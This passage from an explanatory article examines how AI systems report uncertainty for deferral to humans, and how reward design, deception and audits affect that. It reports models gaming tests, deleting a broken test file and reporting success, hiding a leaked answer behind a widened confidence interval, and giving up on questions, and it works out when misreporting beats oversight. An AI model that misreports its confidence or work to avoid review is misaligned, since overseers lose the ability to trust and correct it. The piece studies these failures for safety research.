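The log score alone also reduced accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones, which is consistent with it giving up where it was least likely to succeed. By the end of training, some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

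The theory predicts the incentive to give up better than it predicts the result of training. On hard BigMath problems, correctness-only training reached 32% accuracy, below the 50% limit, yet doubling the penalty made almost no difference. On easy DeepMath problems, where correctness-only training reached 53%, accuracy collapsed completely under the doubled penalty. One possible reason for the collapse is that a model is right less often early in training, so it may start giving up before it has learned to solve the problems. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when this behaviour appears.

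Reducing the weight of the log score to about 0.19 removed the problem. At that weight, giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying only on questions with less than about a 1.3% chance of success. Accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

These results come from small models. Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, but on fewer datasets and in versions with about 4 and 2 billion parameters. The main experiments of Damani and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger and could be better both at estimating their chance of success and at exploiting the reward. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models in particular may give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence if the reward covers only calibration.

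### Accurate confidence in a spoiled answer

A model that gives up in this way can be perfectly calibrated. It states a confidence of 0 and is always wrong, so these cases add nothing to its ECE. Its stated confidence is accurate for the answer it gave, but doesn't show how likely it would have been to succeed, given its evidence, if it had tried.

A deferral rule would send these cases to a human, so the system wouldn't act on the wrong answers. The loss depends on the threshold. If the system acts only above 90% confidence, it would have deferred a question with a 30% chance of success anyway. But the human now receives a useless draft instead of one that might have been right, and can no longer tell from the confidence which deferred cases the system nearly solved. If errors do little harm and the threshold is 25%, the system should have acted on that question instead of deferring. In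 effect, the reward sets the threshold at 50%, whatever number the designers chose. On DeepMath the loss was greater, because the model gave up on nearly every question.

An audit of calibration alone would miss this failure. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of a model trained only for correctness would reveal it, especially on hard questions. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy could even rise during training while the model gives up on some questions, which would make the failure harder to find.

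### What a request for help should cost

A designer can also let the model ask for help directly and give that choice its own reward. The rewards set the threshold for asking, as in Chow's rule. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for a request, the model does best to ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Kalai and colleagues show that a reward of 0 for abstaining and a penalty of 3 for an error give the same incentive. The model should never ask if a request is penalized and a wrong answer scores 0. If a request scores as much as a right answer, the model gains nothing by attempting anything difficult.

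Kalai and colleagues tested how penalties for errors affect four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by stating the scoring in the prompt. All four abstained more often as the penalty increased. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA, so each would have done better to abstain every time. The experiment changed only the prompt, not the training, so it doesn't show how well a model would learn from such penalties.

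Penalties for wrong answers also affect which safeguards developers adopt. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, when the prompt didn't mention scoring, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but right answers also fell from 71% to 61%. The safeguard made the model worse by accuracy, but it raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error was penalized 1 point.

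A single price teaches the model only whether its chance of success is above or below one threshold. Tan and colleagues show how to reward a full probability by combining many prices. Imagine a separate quiz for every threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, which pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for an error. A model that states confidence $c$ enters every quiz with a threshold below $c$ and abstains from the rest. If $w(t)$ is the weight of each quiz, the total rewards are

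$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Any continuous, non-negative weighting with a finite total for $f$ gives a non-hackable scheme. Setting $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues.

Designers can set the weights to punish overstatement more than understatement, which suits deferral if missed deferrals do more harm than needless ones. With equal weights, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.130 by stating 90% and only 0.047 by stating 50%. The ordinary Brier term would subtract 0.04 either way. In the experiments, schemes that punished overstatement more tended to produce models that were less overconfident. But equal weights also lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 0.53 to 0.33, even though, according to the theorem, the model has no incentive to answer badly.

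Combining a reward for honest confidence with a penalty for deferral is riskier. Suppose a model receives the reward of Damani and colleagues, a human reviews every answer with a stated confidence below 90%, and each review reduces the model's reward by 0.1. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of $0.36 - 0.1 = 0.26$. Stating 90% gives $0.36 - 0.09 = 0.27$ and avoids the review. The model would gain by exaggerating in this way for every answer with a chance between about 58% and 90%, so none of these would be reviewed. Even a penalty of 0.01 would reward exaggeration whenever the chance was between 80% and 90%. If each review instead added a bonus of 0.1, the model would send every case to a human, because lowering a stated confidence from 100% to just under 90% reduces the expected reward by only about 0.01.

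Designers can avoid this by leaving the cost of reviews out of the training reward and using it only to choose the threshold. They also have to decide what the stated confidence refers to when they grade it. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without the necessary information should answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. A rule that uses only the confidence number would send the guess to a human but accept "not enough information" without review.

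## What if the model misreports on purpose?

A badly designed reward can teach a model to exaggerate its confidence even if the model has no aim of its own. But to misreport on purpose, a model must hold an estimate different from the one it reports, have an aim that a human check would obstruct, and expect to avoid detection often enough to make the false report worthwhile.

### When understating uncertainty pays

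Suppose that a faithful report would trigger a deferral, and that the model gains $b$, measured by its own aim, if it acts without review. With probability $q$ someone discovers the misreport. The model then loses $L$, for instance because its operators retrain it or restrict what it may do. Understating its uncertainty pays when

$$b > qL$$

In a deferral system, the chance $q$ of catching a misreport tends to be small, because humans seldom look at the cases the system handles alone. If reviewers check a random 2% of those cases and recognise every misreport they see, the loss from being caught must be at least 50 times the gain from misreporting to remove the incentive. In practice they will recognise fewer. An honest system that reports 95% confidence is still wrong one time in twenty, so a single confident error doesn't show that the system misreported.

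In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse this trade-off as a two-round game. In each round, an AI agent learns whether its task is easy or hard and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it herself, and she sees how well the agent performs only if she pays. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic ones try to earn fees. In the numerical version, agents succeed at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones.

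A strategic agent with a hard task can bluff to earn the first fee. If one failure would end the user's trust, an agent that bluffs also loses the second fee with probability 0.85. An agent that gives the first fee a weight of $\delta$ and the second a weight of $1-\delta$ therefore gains by bluffing on every hard task when $\delta > 0.85(1-\delta)$, that is, when $\delta$ is above about 0.46. If the user's trust would survive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task whatever the weights.

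Making agents more patient doesn't make them honest either. Arghal and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which strategic agents are consistently honest. If the user expected them to be, she would blame every failure on bad luck, so an agent could bluff without risk.

### A confident plan needs no false number

Agents in this game have to lie because the user asks about what they want to hide. Many deferral rules depend on something else, such as how likely an action is to work. Suppose a model that manages a hospital's records plans to copy them to an outside server, and is 99% sure both that the copying will work and that the staff would forbid it. Under a rule based on the chance of success, the model can truthfully report 99% and go ahead. Its confidence could be perfectly calibrated across thousands of such actions without ever triggering deferral.

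The off-switch game shows why better uncertainty estimates wouldn't help. The robot in that game benefits from deferring because its objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, which the human knows better than it does. Suppose instead that an action has a utility of $+10$ under the robot's own objective and $-20$ for the human, and that the robot has both values. The robot gets 10 by acting and 0 by deferring, because the human would switch it off. A more accurate estimate of the human's preferences would only make the robot's prediction that she would switch it off more certain.

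Training for calibration does not solve this problem. Deceptive and honest models both earn the highest Brier reward by stating accurate confidence in their answers, so the reward does not push a deceptive model to change its aim. Conformal calibration has the same limitation if the labels record only whether each answer was right.

Designers can instead ask the model how likely the responsible human is to approve the action. The model that plans to copy the records must then either report a low number, which triggers deferral, or state something it believes to be false. If it lies, its report will differ from its own estimate, and overseers can at least look for that difference. Cohen and colleagues' imitator relies on a similar question, what the demonstrator would do, but it uses a set of models, so honest ones may outvote a deceptive one. Training a single model to predict approval doesn't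 guarantee honest answers later, because a deceptive model also has an incentive to predict accurately during training.

### What laboratories have observed

Training gaming means behaving in ways that score well in training without having the aim that the designers meant to instil. Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's system card (April 2026), describes two episodes that resemble it. In one, the model used macros after being told not to, and added an unused variable to declare that it had used none. In the other, it deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion.

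Anthropic examined both episodes with a tool that translates a network's internal activations into text. The translations mentioned a grader, and in the first episode they mentioned misleading it, though the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading. Anthropic did not test whether these internal states affected what the model did. In a separate comparison, researchers cut off transcripts just before a bad action and let two versions of the model continue them. The fully trained version cheated on tasks more often than the version from before post-training, but deceived or concealed slightly less often.

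The same system card reports that in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised an evaluation, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the clear cases, the model's text gave no hint of this. In 465 coding sessions from Anthropic's internal use, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the simulated conversations often involved higher stakes than ordinary coding.

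In an earlier version of the model, researchers also suppressed the internal representations of being tested. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly as cooperation with users who wanted to do harm, and the effect on deception was small. The model's behaviour in tests therefore depended partly on recognising them, which is a reason to doubt that calibration measured in tests will carry over to deployment.

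In at least one documented case, a model misstated its uncertainty strategically. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. An accidentally broad search returned the answer anyway. The model submitted the leaked figure but widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight." It overstated its uncertainty to hide where the answer came from. Anthropic saw such cover-ups in a few transcripts from earlier versions and in none from the final version.

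The evidence for understated uncertainty comes from an experiment in which the prompt gave the model a motive. Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in the agent's role. The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that it earned a fee whenever the user delegated, and what its true chance of success was. Over 4,000 reports, it claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and low confidence on fewer than 2% of easy ones. It bluffed 12 to 16 percentage points more often once the weight on the first fee passed the threshold of 0.46. Bluffing also rose where the user's trust would have survived a failure, although the theory predicts a constant rate there. Judging by the payoffs it said it expected, the model underestimated how secure its reputation was.

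In a second test the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate its own accuracy.

| | Asked directly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus that on wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

A deferral threshold of 0.90 would therefore have let through about twice the share of errors in the game, 26% instead of 13%. Remapping the reported confidence levels can't fully fix this, because the reports also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the two-round game, Arghal and colleagues calculate that bluffing at the measured rate eliminates 68% of what users would gain from an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss.

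The experiment shows that a current model will distort its confidence when a prompt gives it a reason to, but not that training produces such a reason. Neither study reports a model that understated its uncertainty to avoid review and pursue an aim it had acquired on its own.

### What an audit can certify

An outside auditor can test a model's reported confidence but can't observe its aims. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit for cases where the institution that owns a model lowers the model's confidence for a chosen group. A lender, for example, could lower confidence for certain applicants to send them into a long manual review without openly rejecting them.

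Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can always make a feed-forward network, the basic type in which signals pass from input to output without loops, misreport its confidence. For any region defined by upper and lower limits on chosen inputs, there is a second network that adds constants of the owner's choosing to the raw scores inside the region and has the same outputs as the original everywhere else. Adding the constants changes the confidence. The study concerns lowered confidence, but suitable constants could also raise it.

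In practice, further training produced the effect with almost no change in accuracy, so an audit that measured only accuracy would not have detected it.

| Data | Targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy on the group, before and after | Calibration error at the targeted confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Applicants under 35 with low credit scores who want home-improvement loans | 2.16% | 93.61%, 93.73% | 0.11 |
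| Adult (income) | Married people in professional jobs | 8.39% | 76.32%, 76.25% | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 1.00% | 91.98%, 92.15% | 0.58 |
| UTKFace (age) | White men | 22.92% | 61.68%, 61.75% | 0.33 |

The audit looks for this calibration error. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, so the institution can keep its model secret. It has four steps:

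1. The institution commits to a model. This fixes the network's weights cryptographically without disclosing them.
2. For every case in a reference set with known answers, it proves that the committed model really produces the probabilities it claims.
3. It sorts the cases into bins by confidence and adds up the confidence and the right answers in each bin, while the model's outputs stay hidden.
4. It proves whether the gap between average confidence and accuracy is below a public tolerance in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

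The second step on its own would certify only that the institution had computed the confidence correctly. The altered network assigns low confidence to willows, so a proof of its output would be valid despite the dishonesty. A proof that the institution had trained the model properly would give more assurance, but existing methods are feasible only for simple models. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compare the confidence with actual outcomes. A failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove dishonesty, because ordinary training also leaves models miscalibrated.

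The overall expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.066 to 0.182, which is more than the targeted willow images can account for. They make up 1% of the test set, so changing their confidence can move the ECE by at most about 0.02. Either the training also altered confidence on other images or the calculation weighted the bins differently. A change confined to the targeted images would barely affect the overall ECE, which is a good reason to check each bin separately.

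### Cases the audit doesn't cover

Even a check of every bin depends on which cases are in the reference set. Suppose the bin around 20% confidence holds 100 ordinary images, of which the model gets 20 right, and 100 willows, of which it gets 92 right. Accuracy in the bin is 56%, far above the stated confidence. If the bin holds only ten willows and the model gets nine right, accuracy is about 26%. With no willows, it is 20%, and the model appears perfectly calibrated. When Rabanser and colleagues removed growing shares of the targeted cases from their reference sets, detection became steadily less reliable. Slight underconfidence remained even after they had removed all of them, probably because the training had also lowered confidence on similar cases.

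The institution may supply the reference set, which takes fewer resources, but the auditor must then trust it to include the relevant cases. Computing time and data transfer also limit how large the set can be. On a laptop, the proofs for the 9,000 credit applications would take about an hour. For the 4,741 faces, they would take about 18 days and exchange about 6 terabytes of data, even though the network is tiny compared with a modern language model.

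Overstated confidence, the more dangerous error for deferral, is likely to be harder to find this way. The altered willows stand out because few other images have a confidence near 20%, whereas the bins near 100% are usually crowded. Suppose the system states 99% confidence on 5,050 cases, and is right 99% of the time on 5,000 of them but only 60% of the time on the other 50. Accuracy in the bin is 98.6%, only 0.4 percentage points too low. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall error of 1 to 3 points, and at that tolerance the bin would pass. The system would then make about 20 errors on those 50 cases without deferring, much as the conformal guarantee held despite the 100 catastrophic cases among 10,000. An auditor could find the problem by checking the group separately, but only if they knew which group to check.

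If a model can recognise evaluations, the uncovered cases could be all those that don't look like tests. Conformal calibration leaves the same gap.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Economists and statisticians have studied the related problem of whether a test can distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who is bluffing. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) recounts Foster and Vohra's finding that a calibration test can't do this, because a charlatan who knows nothing about the weather can always produce calibrated forecasts.

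In one strategy of this kind, the charlatan forecasts in steps of 10% and records how often rain has followed each forecast. If one of the forecasts has matched its recorded frequency so far, he repeats it. Otherwise he finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower of which has been too low and the higher too high, and picks one at random. Rain brings the higher forecast's record closer to the forecast, and a dry day does the same for the lower one, so no sequence of weather can keep making both records worse.

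Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to every test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. According to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), he showed that if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass such a test, a completely uninformed one can also produce forecasts that are likely to pass, whatever happens. The argument treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the probabilities of the outcomes to make the forecaster fail. A forecaster who knew those probabilities would be likely to pass by reporting them. The minimax theorem implies that, if both sides may randomise, the forecaster has a single random strategy that does equally well without knowing them, whatever the outcomes.

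These results still leave room for useful audits. The weather strategy works only if the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, so an auditor can block it by withholding the answers until all the reports are in. Continuous monitoring of calibration in deployment, where the system receives the outcomes of earlier cases, is therefore more vulnerable than a blind test on randomly drawn cases. Sandroni's theorem also applies only to tests that an informed expert would pass whatever process generates the data. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing when the process is exchangeable, which conformal prediction also assumes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed another in *A nonmanipulable test*.

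*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can also pass a calibration test dishonestly, and may get a higher payoff than by telling the truth. Suppose a model knows it is 98% likely to be right on 600 cases and 80% likely on another 400. If it defers cases below 90%, honest reports would defer the 400 and leave about 12 errors unreviewed. If the model instead reports 90.8% on all 1,000, it is perfectly calibrated, defers nothing and leaves about 92 errors unreviewed. A model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would produce the same reports, so a reviewer couldn't tell from these numbers alone whether the model was hiding what it knew.

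### Rewarding the ability to find out

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) replaces the test with a contract that the forecaster may accept or refuse. If experts differ from charlatans only in what they already believe, no contract works, because any contract that every expert would accept, every charlatan would accept too. The result changes if experts can gather information after accepting and charlatans can't.

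One proposed contract pays the forecaster a fixed sum to name the least likely outcome, and charges a penalty if that outcome occurs. Suppose there are two possible outcomes and two theories, each of which gives a different outcome a probability of 3/4. The payment is 45 and the penalty is 100. A charlatan who finds both theories equally plausible has a 1/2 chance of paying the penalty, so he would lose 5 on average and refuses the contract. An expert who starts with the same belief can pay 5 for a pilot study that points to the right theory three times in four. Naming the outcome that this theory makes less likely lowers the chance of the penalty to 3/8, so the expert gains 2.5 on average after paying for the study.

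A charlatan who is certain of one theory, rightly or wrongly, expects the penalty only a quarter of the time, so he expects to gain 20 and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all experts can deter charlatans of every belief. The method can therefore screen out an ignorant forecaster who recognises his ignorance, but an overconfident one may get through. It also works only if the forecaster cares about the payment and the penalty, and a designer can't assume that of a model with a hidden aim.

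An auditor can learn more by comparing several forecasters on the same cases. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* describes Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the group makes. In the example of the 1,000 cases, suppose a second model truthfully reports the first model's chance of being right as 98% or 80%, depending on the case. On the 400 cases where the second model reports 80%, the first still reports 90.8% but is right only 80% of the time, so it fails. Feinberg and Stewart proved that an informed, truthful forecaster passes whatever the others do, and that an ignorant one can pass alongside it only under a small set of processes. The test therefore depends on having at least one forecaster that knows the probabilities and reports them truthfully.

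## Can disagreement between several models replace a model's own report?

The cross-calibration test exposes a dishonest forecaster by comparing it with one that reports the truth. A deferral system can make a similar comparison while it runs by consulting several models and asking a human whenever they disagree. Deferral then depends on at least one model disagreeing when the others are wrong, rather than on any single model's report of its own uncertainty.

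### The veto of an honest model

Suppose a system must decide whether to copy a hospital's records to an outside server. A deceptive model gives copying a probability of 0.999, and an honest one gives it 0.001. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed uses the lowest probability that any model gives to each action. It therefore copies the records with probability 0.001, leaves them alone with probability 0.001, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.998. The deceptive model can't prevent the question by reporting more confidence. It can make the system act without asking only by matching the honest model's prediction, in which case the system does what the honest model would have done.

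In February 2021, Cohen posted *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He offered this design as a solution to inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the aim its designers intended. The post drew more than 120 comments.

Evan Hubinger objected that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away". He argued that training produces a neural network, which isn't guaranteed to be a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah replied that in Cohen's design, Bayes' rule takes the place of the training process. It selects among models of the demonstrator, some of which may have aims of their own, and the design limits the chance that one of these controls what the system does. Hubinger accepted that he had misread the setup and marked his comment as no longer endorsed. He still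 thought most of the danger came from the differences between gradient descent, the usual training method, and Bayesian updating. Shah agreed that the result mostly didn't address what makes the problem hard in practice.

It remained unclear whether ordinary training can supply a suitable set of models. Hubinger compared gradient descent to a search that returns only the most probable hypothesis, which leaves no other model to disagree with it. Vanessa Kosoy suggested training several networks from random starting points. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process would probably behave alike, and more so as they grew larger. When Vlad Mikulik raised the same worry, Cohen agreed that such networks might share errors and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

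### How many questions the system has to ask

Even an ideal Bayesian system might have to ask too often. Paul Christiano described a case with $N$ hypotheses about the demonstrator, one of them right, and $N$ decisions that could each end in catastrophe. At one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the right one predicts a different action. At each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the rest, which predict the right action. The system sees one hypothesis disagree with all the others every time, so it has to ask all $N$ times. If the hypotheses start with equal weight, $N$ is 1 divided by the prior weight of the true one.

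Cohen accepted the conclusion but thought the case was unrealistic for most of the learning process. Early on, most wrong hypotheses make frequent mistakes, so each answer from the demonstrator eliminates many of them, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of $N$. The hypotheses that survive this phase are competent, and the deceptive ones among them make only strategically timed errors. From then on, the number of questions can grow with the ratio of the deceptive hypotheses' prior weight to the true hypothesis's prior weight.

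Christiano thought this ratio could be enormous. A model might take a trillion bits to describe, and he wouldn't be surprised if the true model took 100 bits more than an effective deceptive one. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, the ratio would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Asking that many questions at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Cohen guessed that the true hypothesis takes fewer bits to specify than a deceptive one. A deceptive hypothesis has to compute what the demonstrator would do and then when to depart from it, so the first part alone should be shorter than the whole. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

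Cohen also expected many deceptive hypotheses to err at the same time, because they would have much more to gain at some moments than at others. One question to the demonstrator would then eliminate all of them. Spreading out their errors would exhaust the demonstrator and help the remaining hypotheses, but any hypothesis that erred early would be eliminated without gaining anything itself. Christiano answered that competent hypotheses would avoid erring whenever a question was likely, which would spread out their errors anyway. Neither proved his estimate of the ratio.

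### Voting with a margin

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a voting rule with a simple bound on the number of questions the system asks the human. The rule assumes two possible actions and hypotheses that each predict one of them with certainty. Let $\delta$ be a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and $\epsilon$ an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the deceptive ones. The system first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below $\delta$. At each decision, it adds up the prior weight of the hypotheses that predict each action, counting only those that have made no mistake so far. It takes the action with more weight if the lead is greater than $\epsilon$ or the other action has no support, and otherwise asks the human.

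Suppose deceptive hypotheses hold at most 0.1 of the weight. If the first action has 0.50 of the weight and the second has 0.30, the system takes the first. Even if all the deceptive weight supports that action, the other hypotheses still prefer it by 0.40 to 0.30. If the split is 0.42 to 0.38, the system asks the human, because removing 0.1 from the first action would put the second ahead by 0.38 to 0.32. The human's answer then eliminates every hypothesis that disagrees with it.

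The system asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so at first each answer removes about half the remaining weight. After about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ questions, only about $\epsilon$ is left. From then on each answer may remove just one hypothesis, but each has a weight of at least $\delta$, so there can be only about $\epsilon/\delta$ more questions. Up to constant factors, the total is at most

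$$\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the first phase takes about 3 questions and the second up to 100,000. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for a demonstrator who never acts at random. For one who does, he expected the bound to grow with the square of $\epsilon/\delta$, which would be ten billion here. The rule doesn't remove his original worry, because $\epsilon/\delta$ is the same ratio of deceptive to true weight.

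Kosoy also assumed that asking can't make a safe action unsafe, and noted that this is open to question. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a May 2021 critique of Cohen's approach, treats this assumption as the most serious flaw. A deceptive model can still control when the system asks, even if it can't choose the action. It could make a self-driving car stop for advice in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre, or have the system ask when the model expects the human to give a poor answer.

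### When deceptive models err together

An accurate model can block a bad action only if the system still consults it. Koen Holtman illustrated this with ten billion candidate models of equal weight. One models the demonstrator correctly. The others behave perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted, then all output actions that would kill her. In Cohen's design, the parameter $\alpha$ determines how many models the system consults. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, it consults 10,000, so the chance that the correct model is included is one in a million. If it is left out, the consulted models all agree and the system acts. If $\alpha$ is below one in ten billion, the system consults every candidate, so the correct model can block the action.

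Hubinger worried that deceptive models could wait to defect until the true model had dropped out. Cohen answered that the models can't communicate, and that any model that defected early would benefit from the others' waiting. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that the models might not need to bargain if their aims overlapped, because each might prefer that any of them succeed rather than none.

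Models from similar training runs are especially likely to share the same flaws. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe model, 29 runs would give about a 95% chance of at least one. If the training method determines whether the result is safe, either all 29 models are safe or none are, and the chance stays at 10%. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues that real training is probably much closer to the second case.

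### Consensus sampling

Cohen's design needs a posterior over models of one person. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a related idea to a handful of finished generative models. Their algorithm takes $k$ models, of which it assumes that some unknown $s$ are safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
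2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$.
3. Return $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all $k$.

If the algorithm hasn't returned anything after $R$ rounds, it abstains, and a designer could then pass the case to a human.

If three models, two of them safe, give an ordinary output probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the algorithm accepts it with probability $0.025/0.03$, or about 83%. If the third model gives a piece of sabotaged code a probability of 0.9 and the safe models each give it 0.0001, the algorithm draws this code in about 30% of rounds but accepts it only about once in 3,000 draws. The chance of returning it in any one round is therefore 0.0001, the same as when sampling from a safe model alone.

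This leads to a guarantee for every set $U$ of unsafe outputs, even if nobody can define or recognise that set:

$$\Pr(\text{output in } U) \le R \times (\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models})$$

The other models may behave in any way, but the safe ones must meet two conditions. Each must have a very low chance of producing an unsafe output, because the bound multiplies their average risk by the number of rounds, $R$, and doesn't protect against a mistake that they all make. They must also overlap, by giving substantial probability to the same outputs. Overlap is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output. With three models and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe ones, the chance of abstaining is at most $0.9^R$. That is 35% after 10 rounds and 4% after 30, but with 30 rounds the bound on risk rises to 30 times the safe models' average.

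Overlap is easiest when there are few possible answers, such as when choosing between two actions. Kalai and colleagues warn that it may shrink exponentially with the length of a text, because even two safe models rarely write the same page. In their test on images, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned such a picture, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the other two sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, which separately developed models wouldn't do.

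*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often, and that unsafe models can collude by giving safe outputs very low probabilities. It proposes a variant that returns an output after $R$ failed rounds instead of abstaining. This removes the signal that deferral needs, since repeated failure to agree is the reason to ask a human. The variant's risk bound also includes a term for these forced answers, and that term is negligible only if the models overlap enough. For example, if each of ten rounds succeeds with probability 0.001, the variant forces an answer 99% of the time.

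### From ensembles to repeated samples

Engineers had used disagreement as an uncertainty signal well before these proposals. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularised ensembles of neural networks, known as deep ensembles. EnsembleDAgger soon applied the idea to imitation learning, letting the learner act only when the ensemble's proposed actions vary little and their average is close to what the expert would do.

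Models in an ensemble usually share their architecture and training data, so they can also make the same mistakes. In the photograph experiment by Johnson and colleagues, eight networks gave the same variance on the harder images even though their error nearly tripled.

With large language models, researchers more often compare repeated answers from a single model. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. It then computes

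$$-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If eight of ten answers mean Paris and two mean Rome, the result is 0.72 bits. If all ten mean Rome, it is zero, although the answer is wrong. Repeated sampling can reveal an unstable answer but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Probes that predict semantic entropy from a network's activations inherit this limit.

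Models can often repeat the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, in 77% of cases at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its majority answer was wrong in 36% of the cases with that level of agreement. Different prompts didn't help much, since on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tried the question. These models date from 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones.

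A second model can reveal some of these errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that when a model answered consistently, other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong. Their signal adds the variation among a single model's answers to the disagreement between models, measured as how much less similar in meaning answers from different models are than repeated answers from the same one. Across five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks with long answers, the combined signal was a better guide to when to abstain than the variation within one model alone.

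*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a simpler method, which measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure separated right from wrong answers better than the first model's own entropy did in 12 of 15 model pairs.

### How often different models make the same mistake

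A second model helps only on questions where it doesn't make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes on two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Comparing better models' answers may therefore miss a larger share of their errors, even though they make fewer.

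*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

In an invented example, two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, and the system defers when they disagree. In the first row of the table, their errors are independent. In the other two rows, both models are wrong on 12% of questions, and the rates of agreement come from Helm and the Colombian test.

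| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Questions both get wrong | Questions the system answers alone | Errors among those | Share of the first model's errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4% | 65% | 2% | 7% |
| 60% | 12% | 79% | 9% | 36% |
| 87% | 12% | 82% | 13% | 52% |

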